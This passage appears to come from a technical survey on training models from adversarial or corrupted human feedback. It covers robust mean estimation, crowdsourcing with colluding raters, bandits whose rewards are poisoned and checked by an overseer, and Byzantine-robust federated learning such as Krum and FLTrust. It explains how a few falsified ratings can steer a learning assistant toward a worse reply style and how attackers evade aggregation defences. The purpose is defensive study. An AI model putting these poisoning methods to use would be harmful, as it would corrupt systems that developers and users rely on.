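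Real groups overlap at the edges. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) sketch a proof that allows for this, which they trace to earlier work by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart. The proof assumes that honest feedback follows a bell curve (a Gaussian) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A point is plausible if a fraction h of the data forms such a bell curve centred on it. The developer builds a list of plausible points one at a time, adding a point only if it is far from all those already listed. When no more points can be added, the true centre must be close to a point on the list, because the true centre is itself plausible.

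The list is short, which can be shown by dividing the space into regions, each containing everything nearest to one listed point. If the points are at least 10√log(1/h) standard deviations apart, at least half of each bell curve falls inside its region. Each region then holds at least h/2 of the data, so there can be at most 2/h regions. With h = 0.3, the list has at most six points, at least about 11 standard deviations apart.

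Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return a limited number of answers, at least one of which is within a stated error of the truth. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced this idea in 2008, by analogy with error-correcting codes. In semi-verified learning, the learner also has a few verified examples, such as the overseer's judgments, and can use them to choose among the answers.

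### How close the best candidate comes

Charikar and colleagues don't need the bell curve. They assume only that honest data has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. From about d/h pieces of feedback in d dimensions, their algorithm returns a list of about 1/h candidates, one of which lies within a distance of order

σ × √(log(2/h) / h)

of the true mean. This is σ/√h apart from the logarithm. If h is at least 0.51, a single answer is enough.

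More feedback doesn't reduce this error. Suppose all the feedback forms one cloud with standard deviation σ. The honest feedback, a fraction h of the total, could be any part of the cloud, including a part near the edge, so its average can be roughly σ/√h from the centre.

An error this large makes a plain approval rate worthless. If h = 0.3 and half of all ratings are thumbs-up, the honest 30% could all have approved or all have disapproved, so the true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

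The result is useful in high dimensions because the error doesn't grow with d. In training, each piece of feedback pulls the model's parameters in some direction, so it acts like a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. With 10,000 parameters, a typical honest point can lie about 100σ from the honest average, because noise adds up across dimensions. At h = 0.3, the best candidate on the list is about 2.5σ from that average, if the constant in the formula is 1.

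The algorithm first fits a separate set of parameters to every piece of feedback, with a penalty that keeps all the sets inside a small ellipsoid. It then tests each piece by replacing its parameters with the best available average of many other pieces' parameters. An honest piece resembles many others, so it fits almost as well after the replacement. A piece that fits much worse is probably an outlier, and the algorithm lowers its weight and starts again. Honest feedback may lose some weight, but the proof shows that it keeps at least half. An attacker can therefore avoid exposure only by staying close to the honest data, which limits the damage.

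The 1/h list requires a loss that curves upward strongly enough to have one clear minimum, as squared error does. For other losses, user feedback still narrows the parameters down to a small ellipsoid, and in some settings a single verified example is then enough to pick a good point inside it. Charikar and colleagues note that their bound is almost uninformative for linear classification with the logistic loss. It limits the excess loss only to order 1/√h, which is more than 1, while a model that ignores its input already has a loss of only 0.69. Reward models commonly use this same loss on pairs of replies, so the guarantee isn't useful for them either.

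### Choosing from the list

Chen and colleagues describe a simple way to choose a candidate from the list. They compare every pair of candidates at least 4ε apart, where ε is the error of the best candidate. For each pair, they project the verified examples onto the line through the two candidates and average the projections. The candidate on the same side of the midpoint as that average wins. With enough verified examples, the best candidate wins all its comparisons. Any other undefeated candidate must be within 4ε of the best one, and so within 5ε of the truth.

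The chance that a contest goes wrong falls exponentially with the number of verified examples, so the number needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list.

When the data is bell-shaped, one or two verified examples can be enough. If the list has six candidates and the best is 2.5σ from the truth, that candidate has about a 97% chance of winning all its contests with one verified example and a 99.9% chance with two. The chosen answer is then within 12.5σ of the truth. Getting that close by averaging verified examples alone would take about 64 of them for 10,000 parameters and 640 for 100,000. The saving comes entirely from the number of parameters, which affects averaging but not the contests, because each contest takes place along a single line.

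Charikar and colleagues also show that the conversion works in reverse. If a method needs k verified examples, the developer can instead draw many random sets of k examples from the user feedback and run the method on each. About (1/h)^k sets are enough for one to contain only honest feedback. With h = 0.3, replacing five verified examples this way produces a list of about 400 answers.

### A manager and a crowd of raters

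Steinhardt and colleagues study a crowdsourcing problem in which a manager wants to find the best items in a large collection, such as the best tenth of replies. A fraction h of the raters are reliable, and the rest may collude and may know how the reliable ones behave. The manager can rate only a few items.

The method starts by assigning each rater a random selection of items. The ratings go into a table with one row per rater and one column per item, where most cells are empty. Two raters seldom share any items, so the manager can't find the reliable group by comparing raters in pairs.

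Next, the algorithm fills in the table with a guess at every rater's top items. If reliable raters roughly agree, their completed rows should be nearly identical, and a table with many identical rows has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate most of it. The algorithm therefore searches for the table that best matches the observed ratings while keeping the sum of its singular values small, a standard substitute for rank that is easier to compute with. The limit on this sum has to be loose enough to allow about 1/h different groups, because the attackers could imitate the reliable group with the items shuffled.

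Each row may also select only a fixed share β of the items. Without this rule, a spammer could give top marks to a random half of the items and the lowest marks to the rest. If only a tenth of the items are good, that spammer would have more influence than an honest rater who gives top marks to only a tenth.

After the crowd has finished, the manager rates a random sample of items. The algorithm scores each row by adding up the manager's ratings of the items that row selects. It keeps the highest-scoring fraction h of rows, averages them, and randomly rounds the average to a definite set of items. It then uses a second batch of the manager's ratings to check whether rounding lowered the quality too much, and rounds again if it did.

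With high probability, the selected items are on average at most about ε worse than the true best ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from logarithms and constants, the work required is

manager: 1/(βε²) ratings, and each rater: 1/(βh³ε⁴) ratings.

Neither number grows with the size of the crowd if there are as many raters as items. If items outnumber raters, each rater's share rises in proportion.

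With β = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and h = 0.3, the manager must provide about 1,000 ratings, as many as the overseer in the running case produces in a week. Including the omitted logarithm would multiply this by about six. But each rater must rate about 3.7 million items, which is more ratings than all users together supply in a week. The theorem therefore applies only to collections with at least 3.7 million items and at least as many raters, or about 14 trillion ratings in all.

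The proof may require more ratings than the problem does. Steinhardt and colleagues hope that when there are as many raters as items, the true requirement is closer to log(1/h)/(min(h, β)ε²), which would be about 1,200 ratings from each rater in this example. They have a matching lower bound only for the number of ratings the manager must make, and only when h is no larger than β.

The manager's work depends only logarithmically on h. If an attacker adds accounts until h falls from 0.3 to 0.03, the manager's work rises by less than half, while each rater's work rises a thousandfold. A chatbot also lacks the random assignment that the theorem requires. Users mostly rate replies to their own prompts, so a typical reply has only one rating, from the person who chose the topic. To use this method, the developer would have to show replies to other users chosen at random.

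### Higher accuracy at a higher price

An error of one or more standard deviations is too large for many purposes. Chen and colleagues asked whether a longer list could contain a more accurate answer. For bell-shaped honest data with the same known spread in every direction, they prove that a list of length

L = exp(O(log²(1/h) / ε²))

contains an answer within ε standard deviations of the truth, for any small ε. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. They also prove that no method can manage with a much shorter list.

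To see why accuracy requires such a long list, suppose half of the data forms one large bell curve, and a smaller bell curve, with a fraction h of the data, sits slightly to one side. Nearly all of the smaller curve fits beneath the large one, so an attacker needs to add only a little data at the far edge to make the shifted centre plausible. Each addition is so small that the attacker can make one in each of exponentially many directions, and the list has to include a candidate for every direction.

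Choosing from the list takes about log(L)/ε² verified examples, which works out to log²(1/h)/ε⁴. Using verified examples alone would take d/ε², where d is the number of dimensions. With h = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, choosing from the list takes about 14,500 verified examples, while using verified examples alone takes 100 per dimension. User feedback therefore reduces the number of verified examples needed only above roughly 145 dimensions. With 5,000 dimensions, it reduces the number from 500,000 to 14,500.

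The algorithm behind this result first uses high-order statistics of the data to find a small subspace that nearly contains every plausible centre. It then searches a fine grid in that subspace for points surrounded by a fraction h of the data in roughly the right shape. For fixed h and ε, the running time is polynomial in d. But the algorithm needs d^(O(log L)) + exp(L) pieces of feedback, and its running time grows even faster. Even at ε = 0.5, L is about 330 if the constant is 1, and exp(330) is about 10^143. So the theorem shows that a few verified examples can be enough in principle, but it doesn't give developers a usable method at this accuracy.

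### Many users who each rate a few items

A different approach tolerates a very small honest fraction. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider items with a yes-or-no value, where each user rates a random set of r items. Honest users err independently on each item with probability p. Recovery of nearly all the values is possible if

h > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

If each user rates ten items and honest users never err, it is enough for just over 1 in 1,024 users to be honest. If honest users are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about 1 in 357, and at 40% it is about 1 in 6.

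Ten yes-or-no ratings can form 1,024 patterns. If more than 1/1,024 of the users who rated a given ten items are honest and error-free, the correct pattern must make up more than 1/1,024 of all those users' responses, so the developer can rule out every pattern that doesn't. This always eliminates at least one pattern, because 1,024 patterns can't each make up more than 1/1,024 of the responses. Repeating this for every set of ten items leaves only a limited number of substantially different solutions, however many items there are, and the developer can use a few verified values to choose among them.

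For example, suppose the data shows only that all the items have the same value. Then they are either all good or all bad, and verifying one item settles which. At the threshold, dishonest users can fill in the missing patterns so that every pattern is equally common, and the feedback then contains no information.

This requires a huge number of users, which must grow roughly as the number of items to the power r. With ten ratings per user, 1,000 items would take about 10^30 users. With a more realistic two ratings per user, 1,000 items need on the order of a million users, and h has to exceed 25%, or 31% if honest users err 10% of the time. About 90 verified items would then be enough to get 90% of the values right, ignoring constants. Meister and Valiant's fast algorithm needs more verified items, about 700 in this case and tens of millions with ten ratings per user.

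The method is meant to handle people with different preferences as well as attackers. In the paper's main example, a company has a large market survey and wants to know what students prefer, but the survey doesn't record who is a student. A few students rate a few products, and the method uses their ratings to infer the preferences of all the students in the survey. In the running case, the method would find the users who share the overseer's judgment, whether the others are saboteurs or want something else.

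### Removing raters who fail a check

In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023), the developer wants to learn a rule that classifies new items correctly, and can ask many people about the same item and track who gave which answer. Honest workers may make mistakes, but at a rate below h/16, so with h = 0.2 they must be right more than 98.75% of the time.

Suppose 80% of the workers are hostile and honest workers err 1% of the time. On any item, the hostile workers and the few mistaken honest ones make up at most 80.2% of the crowd. If more than 80.2% agree on an answer, it must be right, and the developer can accept it without a check. If the majority is smaller, the developer gets a verified answer and removes everyone who got the item wrong. This removes at least 19.8% of the workers, but only about 1% of the honest ones. If the developer could poll the whole crowd,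 four such checks would turn the honest 20% into a clear majority.

The attackers gain nothing by lying together, because a check exposes them, or by answering correctly, because their answers are then useful. The number of verified answers needed depends on h but not on how much data the developer wants to label. The number of crowd labels needed is only a constant multiple of what an error-free crowd would have to supply.

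Zeng and Shen also let workers compare two items, which is often easier than rating one. A medical resident may be able to tell which of two patients is sicker, even if only a specialist can decide who needs intensive care. With comparisons, the number of direct labels falls from roughly d/ε to roughly log(d/ε), where d measures the complexity of the rule and ε is its error rate. Comparisons replace the other labels, so the total number of questions doesn't fall. For a chatbot, this suggests asking the overseer and the most careful users to judge single replies, and everyone else to choose between two. The guarantee still requires a nearly error-free honest group for both kinds of question.

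### When discarding the feedback is still right

These results only seem to conflict with the cutoff rule of Chaudhuri and colleagues, which discards feedback above a certain corruption rate. The proof that this rule is optimal doesn't cover Gaussian data in many dimensions, where trusted judgments alone leave a large error and the methods for hostile majorities help.

With n trusted judgments, the squared error in estimating a Gaussian average is d/n, in units of σ², where d is the dimension. With a hostile majority and a few verified examples, the squared error is roughly 1/h, regardless of d. The next table compares these errors for n = 1,000 and h = 0.3, ignoring constants and logarithms.

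| Dimensions d | Trusted judgments alone | User feedback with verified examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | about 3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 3 |
| 100,000 | 100 | about 3 |

The developer should discard the feedback in the first two rows and use it in the last two. The break-even point is at about 3,300 dimensions. It rises in proportion to n because more trusted judgments reduce the error in the middle column but not in the right column. If the data lie in a ball of fixed radius, the error from n clean samples stays of order 1/n in any number of dimensions, so the developer should still discard the feedback.

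The high-accuracy method's improvement is also within the factor of √d that Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open. In the example with 5,000 dimensions, √d is about 71. The 14,500 verified examples alone give a squared error of 0.34, and the method of Chen and colleagues reduces it to 0.01, a factor of 34.

### When honest users share a mistake

All these methods treat agreement among a large group of users as evidence, and use the overseer to decide which group to believe. This works against attackers because their feedback differs from that of the honest group, but it doesn't work if the honest users share the same mistake.

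Steinhardt and colleagues let reliable raters differ from the manager within a limit. Whenever the manager prefers one item to another, the gap between the manager's two ratings must be at most s times the gap between the rater's, plus an allowance ε₀. Reliable raters can therefore be harsh, lenient or noisy, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order. The bound on the loss in quality becomes (s + 1)ε + ε₀.

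Noise raises s. If raters match the manager exactly on average, s is 1 and the bound is 2ε. If they match the manager's yes-or-no judgments only 60% of the time, s is 5 and the bound is 6ε. More ratings can restore the original bound, but the developer has to make ε three times smaller, which multiplies the manager's work by nine and each rater's by 81.

A bias that users share raises ε₀, and collecting more ratings doesn't lower it. Suppose the overseer scores a plain, correct reply 0.9 and a flattering, wrong one 0.4, while users rate the flattering reply higher. The allowance ε₀ must then be at least 0.5, and the theorem permits the selected replies to be that much worse than the best ones. The developer could instead count those users as dishonest, but if nearly everyone prefers flattery, h would be close to zero and the list may contain no good answer. In that case, the developer would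 only be using the overseer's examples to pick the least bad candidate, and would have to test it on further verified examples to notice the failure.

The theorem also assumes that reliable raters err independently. If a reply cites a convincing but invented source, many careful users will approve it for the same reason. Their ratings form the kind of repeated pattern that the low-rank step preserves, and adding more careful users strengthens that pattern.

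Zeng and Shen's pruning method has a more specific weakness because it uses verified answers only on disputed items. If 85% of users share a misconception and the cutoff is 80.2%, the developer accepts the wrong answer without a check. Checking a few random items on which users agree would catch this misconception. Zeng and Shen mention a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. A majority of that size would trigger a check, but the developer would then remove all those respondents, including many who would have answered other questions well.

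Small biases go undetected for a different reason. In the running case, a gap of five percentage points in approval is a tenth of a standard deviation. The short lists are only guaranteed to be accurate to within one standard deviation or more, so a biased group and an honest group would appear as a single candidate. Separating them would require the high-accuracy method, which needs 14,500 verified examples and an infeasible amount of computation. For a single approval rate, correcting the users' average with the overseer's judgments takes far fewer verified examples and far less computation.

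Finally, most of these algorithms require the developer to supply h without knowing its true value. If the supplied value is too high, the algorithm searches for a larger honest group than exists and fills the remaining places with attackers. A value that is too low is safer but requires more work. In the crowdsourcing theorem, halving h multiplies each rater's work by eight. The attacker also has more control over the true value than the developer does, because the attacker can open new accounts at any time.

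## Theory: when to pay for a check while learning continues

Semi-verified learning starts from a fixed collection of feedback. A model that keeps training, however, affects which feedback it receives, because users can rate only the replies it sends. An attacker can exploit this with a few false ratings. If those ratings lead the model to stop sending a good kind of reply, users can no longer give the ratings that would correct the mistake. The developer therefore has to decide when to use trusted judgments as well as how many to buy.

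### A learner that chooses its own data

The simplest model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K actions and sees a reward between 0 and 1 for that action alone. For an assistant, the actions might be ten styles of reply, with a thumbs-up counting as a reward of 1.

Regret is the total reward the learner loses by not choosing the best action every time. If the best style earns approval for 60% of replies and the assistant uses one that earns 50%, each reply adds 0.1 to the regret. Regret that grows in proportion to T ("linear regret") means the learner keeps making the same mistake.

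A good learner tries every action often enough to compare them, and not much more. If two actions differ by a gap Δ in average reward, it takes about log T/Δ² tries to tell them apart with a one-in-T chance of error. Each try of the worse action loses Δ in average reward, so the regret is about log T/Δ. For T = 1,000,000, log T is 13.8. With a gap of 0.1, the learner needs about 1,400 tries of each worse action, and each such action adds about 140 to the regret, ignoring constants. A standard method, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's average reward so far and always picks the action with the highest total. An action's margin shrinks as the learner tries it more often.

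*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds an attacker who changes the rewards that the learner sees. The contamination C is the total size of these changes, so turning a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down adds 1 to C. Regret is still calculated from the true rewards. In any round, the learner can request verification to see the true reward, and a verification budget n may limit the number of checks.

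### How few false ratings are enough

Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to adopt a particular poor style. The attacker replaces the reward with 0 whenever the assistant uses any other style and leaves the target style's rewards unchanged, so the target style looks best.

A learner with logarithmic regret soon stops trying styles other than the attacker's target. If the target's true average rating is μ, the learner tries each of the others only about log T/μ² times, and the attacker has to falsify only those ratings. With ten styles and μ = 0.5, that is about 500 ratings out of a million, ignoring constants. If the best style has a true average of 0.6, the regret is about 100,000.

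In a fixed dataset, 500 false ratings in a million would move an average by at most 0.0005. They do far more damage here because an efficient learner quickly stops trying actions that look bad, and the sooner it stops, the fewer ratings the attacker has to falsify. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no attack can succeed against every learner with much less contamination. Over a long enough run, UCB tries each action at least log(T/2) times, whatever rewards it receives, and an attack whose contamination grows more slowly than log T can't force linear regret on it.

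The attack works only if the attacker sees which action the learner has picked before changing the reward. Rangi and colleagues call this a strong attacker. A weak attacker must commit to the changes beforehand, so it would need to falsify the rewards of the other nine styles in nearly every round, which brings C close to T. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) measures contamination this way, using the largest change to any action in each round, and lists a method whose regret without checks is about C plus log T/Δ for each inferior action. But users read a reply before they rate it, so hostile users are strong attackers.

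Without checks, a learner can still resist strong attackers if it knows C and keeps trying the alternatives for longer. One such method has regret of about √T + C log T. No method without checks can guarantee regret below the order of C.

### Checking until the answer is clear

Checks can make regret independent of C. To find out how many are necessary, Rangi and colleagues consider an attacker who sets every unverified reward to 0, so only the checks provide information. The chance of picking a wrong action then falls exponentially with the number of checks. Logarithmic regret over T rounds requires that chance to fall nearly to 1/T, which takes on the order of log T checks. If the number of checks grows even slightly more slowly, such as (log T)^0.9, regret grows faster than any fixed power of log T.

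About log T checks are also enough. The simpler of two methods, Secure-ETC (for "explore then commit"), verifies every reward while it compares the actions. It stops comparing when the chance that it has picked the wrong action is at most 1/T, then uses that action for all remaining rounds and ignores further feedback. The expected number of checks is about log T/Δ² for each inferior action. Ten styles with gaps of 0.1 would take about 12,400 checks, ignoring constants.

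Secure-ETC has a small chance of never finishing its comparison. Secure-UCB avoids a separate comparison phase by deciding in each round whether to check:

1. It picks an action by the UCB rule, with a margin based on the number of verified rewards.
2. It makes a cautious estimate of the smallest gap, by taking the lowest plausible average of the leading action and subtracting the highest plausible average of any rival. If the two ranges overlap, the estimate is zero.
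3. It verifies the reward if the action has had no more than 1,200 log T/(estimated gap)² checks so far.

While the estimated gap is zero, this limit is infinite, so the learner checks everything. Once one action is clearly ahead, the limit becomes finite and the checks eventually stop. From then on, with high probability, the learner picks only the best action.

The constant of 1,200 matters in practice. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the limit is at least 1.66 million checks per action, so Secure-UCB would almost certainly verify every rating. If the gap is known to be 0.1, comparing just two actions takes about 1,400 checks of each for the same one-in-a-million chance of error.

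Secure-ETC and Secure-UCB both learn only from the overseer, so they recover from any attack but don't combine the two sources of feedback. Secure-ETC never uses unverified ratings, and Secure-UCB, as written, leaves its estimates unchanged whenever it skips a check. Their guarantees show how many trusted judgments are enough for a developer to do without user feedback.

### Why a fixed budget seems to change the answer

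Rangi and colleagues also prove a result that appears to contradict this one. If the attacker can falsify everything and the learner can make at most n checks, then for some set of rewards the regret is at least of order

T × √(K/n).

Without an attack, a good learner can keep regret to about √(KT) even when the gaps are unknown. Matching that under attack would take a number of checks proportional to T, so full recovery is impossible with a budget that grows more slowly than T, such as one proportional to log T.

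The results differ because the recovery theorem fixes the gap and then lets T grow, while the impossibility proof fixes the budget of n checks and then chooses the gap to suit it. In the impossibility proof, one action, picked at random, has an average reward of 0.5 + 0.25√(K/n), and all the others have 0.5. A larger budget therefore shrinks the gap and makes the best action harder to identify. For a gap that small, the recovery formula would require about 16 × n × log T checks, which always exceeds the budget.

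With ten reply styles and 10,000 checks, the impossibility proof uses a case where the best style leads the next best by only about 0.8 percentage points of approval. Regret is then at least about 5,000 over a million rounds, or half a percentage point of approval per reply. The learner that fails to recover is therefore missing a very small improvement. If the best style led by 11 percentage points or more, the same 10,000 checks would be roughly enough to find it, ignoring constants.

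The theorems also count checks differently, since the recovery theorem limits the expected number and the impossibility theorem sets a hard cap. Recovery can still be possible under a hard cap if the cap is large enough. Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, studies a team of learners who share a capped number of checks. Once the cap exceeds a constant times K log T/Δ², ignoring some factors inside the logarithm, their regret no longer depends on the contamination, even if the attacker can alter nearly every reward. Each learner sends its recommendation with a confidence interval based only on verified rewards, and the others ignore any recommendation that its interval rules out. In simulations with 20 actions and 10,000 rounds, regret dropped sharply once the cap passed the threshold. Shi also found that if each of N learners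 adds every other learner's raw ratings to its own data, the same contamination can do N times as much damage.

The impossibility result also suggests a sensible number of checks. If one check counts as much as one unit of regret, the sum of regret and checks over T rounds is at least of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, which is also roughly the number of checks that balances checking against regret.

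### Letting users refine a verified estimate

When both C and n are limited, a third method, Secure-BARBAR, combines the two kinds of feedback. It first uses its checks, n/K on each action, to obtain a verified average for each. In later rounds it picks actions at random with preset probabilities, which it updates after each stage, and averages the users' ratings. It then limits how far the users' average for an action can differ from the verified average.

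With ten actions and 10,000 checks, each verified average comes from 1,000 checks. At 95% confidence, the margin around each average is about 0.043 plus a sixteenth of that action's current estimated gap. User feedback can therefore determine the order of actions whose verified averages are close, but it can't overturn a large difference.

Apart from logarithms, the number of actions and the regret that any learner has without an attack, the regret is of order

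min(C, T/√n).

Suppose T = 1,000,000, n = 10,000 and C = 100,000, so the attacker can falsify a tenth of the ratings. The second term is then 1,000,000/100 = 10,000. Without checks the regret would be of order 100,000, so checking 1% of the rounds reduces it about tenfold.

The checks begin to help when T/√n falls below C, which happens at n = (T/C)², or 100 checks in this example. This agrees with the result for a corrupted average, where unlimited feedback with corruption rate λ is about as useful as 1/λ² clean labels.

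These figures show how regret scales but don't guarantee a specific amount. In the proof, the contamination term is 256KC, which is 51 million even for two actions, far above the maximum possible regret of one million. The proof also adds at most n for the rounds the learner spends checking, so at this scale, making more than about 10,000 checks wouldn't improve the bound.

The theorem covers only weak attackers, but hostile users are strong attackers. Rangi and colleagues sketch a version for strong attackers that multiplies the regret by a further log T and requires the developer to know C in advance. They leave open the case of a strong attacker with an unknown C.

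### Learning from corrupted comparisons

The bandit version of learning from comparisons is the contextual dueling bandit. In each round the learner receives a prompt, shows two replies and sees which one the user prefers. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, assume that a reply's score is a weighted sum of d known features. A strong attacker can flip up to C of the preference labels. Apart from logarithms, the regret of their method is

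(d√T + dC)/κ,

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred. They prove that no method can do better in general.

With ten features and a million comparisons, the two terms are equal when C is 1,000, or one label in a thousand. If the attacker flips a tenth of the labels, dC alone is a million, as large as the number of comparisons, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

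Dividing by κ makes this worse. The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is 0.25 when two replies score equally, about 0.1 when they differ by two points, and about 0.0025 when they differ by six. Where the curve is flat, a label gives little information about the size of the difference. Di and colleagues have a second method for this curve that removes κ from the √T term, but κ remains in the corruption term because an attacker can choose to flip labels where the slope is smallest.

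The method gives less weight to a comparison when the learner has seen few similar ones, since a false label there would move the estimate most. The weight depends on the two replies, not on who compared them. It also depends on C, the number of flipped labels, which the developer has to guess. If the guess is too high, the regret grows with the guess instead of the true C, and if it is too low, the regret can grow linearly with T. A guess of √T doesn't raise the order of the regret on clean data, and a learner that is nearly optimal on clean data can't guarantee protection against many more than √T flips.

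Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these bounds to other faults. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources that each judge every pair. They assume that each source's preference probabilities differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over all T comparisons. Their method has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, and no method can improve on the larger of the two terms.

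With a million comparisons and 100 sources, √(T/M) is 100. An average deviation of only a hundredth of a percentage point makes ω 100 as well, and with larger deviations, adding sources helps little. If the sources share a bias of five percentage points, ω is 50,000. Pooling the labels can be much worse, with regret of order ω√T, or 100,000 when ω is only 100.

Corruption does more harm when the developer cares about rare bad outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, train a learner to improve the average of its worst outcomes. If these are the worst share q of all outcomes, the regret is of order

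(d/κ)√(T/q) + dC/(κq).

For the average over the worst 5% of outcomes (q = 0.05), the clean term is about 4.5 times as large as for the ordinary average. The corruption term is 20 times as large, because a false label about one of those rare outcomes can count up to 1/q times as much.

Random label errors are easier to handle than deliberately chosen ones. If 10% of labels flip at random, a reply that people prefer 70% of the time appears to win 66% of the time, and a developer who knows the flip rate can work back to the 70%. *SquareχPO* (2025) gives a method that learns from a fixed set of m such labels, with an error that shrinks as 1/√m. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reports a slower rate, 1/m^(1/4), for an earlier robust variant of direct preference optimization. At a million labels, 1/√m is 0.001 and 1/m^(1/4) is about 0.03.

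When the developer doesn't know which labels are wrong, the learner can estimate an error for each one. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a correction to the score difference in every comparison and penalises the size of the correction. Most corrections stay at zero, but a label that strongly contradicts the model receives a large one, which limits the label's influence on the model. This works better against occasional false labels than against a preference for flattery that most users share, because the learner would then treat the few honest objections as the errors.

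None of these preference-learning methods uses verified comparisons. Shi's team of learners does use checks, but those checks reveal numerical rewards for a short list of actions. A developer therefore can't tell from these bounds how many verified comparisons would remove the dC term.

### Many replies, fallible checks and a moving target

An assistant has too many possible replies for a developer to check each one a thousand times. The dueling methods replace the list of actions with d features, but they assume that the developer knows the features and that a weighted sum of them gives the true score. A neural network learns its own features, which change during training.

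The bandit model also assumes that a check reveals the true reward. Averaging over many checks removes ordinary noise, but not a bias in the overseer's judgment. If the overseer overrates one style by more than the gap between its true reward and the best style's, Secure-ETC will settle on that style, and further checks will only increase its confidence in the choice.

The theory's most serious omission for a continually trained model is drift. In total, log T checks can be enough because the theory assumes that each action's average reward never changes, so the learner needs to find the best action only once. After Secure-ETC commits, it would not detect a change in users' needs or an update that made another style better. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) describes the combination of corruption and adversarially changing rewards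 as a different problem, which researchers have only recently begun to study.

In the running case, the 12,400 checks needed to find the best of ten styles would take the overseer more than twelve weeks. By then the developer would have updated the assistant twelve times, so the early checks would apply to a model that had since been replaced.

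## Weighting each contributor by agreement with trusted data

A developer can use trusted judgments to decide how much each user's feedback should count, rather than to assess one reply or style at a time. Researchers have tested this mostly in federated learning, where many phones, hospitals or banks train a shared model without handing over their data. Google uses federated learning to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard. The experiments train real neural networks under attack, so their results don't depend on the theorems' assumptions, but most of the networks classify images.

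In each round, a server sends the current model to the contributors. Each contributor trains a copy on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and applies the result.

A Byzantine contributor can return any update, and one such contributor is enough to control a plain average. If 99 honest updates add up to S and an attacker wants the average of all 100 to be t, the attacker sends 100t − S. An attacker who can't see S can still send a very large update in the desired direction, and the honest updates will barely change the outcome.

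For example, suppose a model has two parameters. Two honest contributors send the updates (3, 4) and (4, −3), and an attacker sends (−60, 80). The plain average is (−17.7, 27), which is far from both honest updates.

### Rules that need an honest majority

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, which gives (3, 4) in this example. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and here it is also (3, 4). Each update pulls on the geometric median with the same force, however far away it is, so one extreme update has little effect. But if more than half of the contributors send the same false update, their combined pull outweighs everyone else's and the geometric median equals that update. The coordinate-wise median does too.

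Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call Krum the first method proved to resist Byzantine contributors in this kind of training. With N contributors, at most f of them hostile, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, keeps the update with the lowest total and discards the rest. The method requires 2f + 2 < N. With 100 contributors, f can be at most 48, in which case Krum uses the 50 nearest neighbours. If 51 attackers sent identical updates, each would have a total of zero and Krum would pick one of them.

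An honest majority is necessary but may not be enough. Honest contributors have different data, so their updates vary, and attackers can hide within that variation. The "A Little Is Enough" attack shifts every parameter by a small multiple of the honest updates' standard deviation. No single value looks unusual, but the shifts add up over thousands of parameters.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, replace the honest majority with a small clean "root dataset" that the server collects itself. Each round has five steps:

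1. The server trains a copy of the current model on the root dataset to get its own update.
2. It computes the cosine of the angle between each contributor's update and its own. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It sets negative cosines to zero. The result is the contributor's trust score.
4. It rescales every contributor's update to the length of its own.
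5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and applies the result to the model.

If the server's own update is (2, 0), the three updates from the example fare as follows.

| Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| (4, −3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| (−60, 80) | −0.6 | 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) |

The weighted average is [0.6 × (1.2, 1.6) + 0.8 × (1.6, −1.2)] / 1.4, or about (1.43, 0). The attacker has no influence, and the honest contributors' sideways movements cancel.

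A better attacker would send (60, 80), which has a cosine of 0.6. After rescaling, the average becomes (1.36, 0.48), which moves the model sideways. An update at an angle θ to the server's adds a sideways push proportional to cos θ × sin θ, which is greatest at 45 degrees. FLTrust therefore limits each attacker's push but can't remove it, and many attackers can push in the same direction.

Cao and colleagues prove that the trained model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of attackers. The proof assumes root data from the same distribution as the contributors' data and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The bound on the final error shrinks as the root dataset grows but doesn't depend on the number of contributors, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that honest contributors improve the model. The evidence that they do comes from experiments.

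### Tests on six datasets

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on two versions of the MNIST handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, CIFAR-10 photographs, phone motion data and images of colorectal tissue. The root dataset had 100 examples, and 20% of the contributors were hostile. The attackers knew every honest update and the server's method. One attack flipped labels, two targeted Krum and the medians, and an adaptive attack searched for the updates that would damage FLTrust most.

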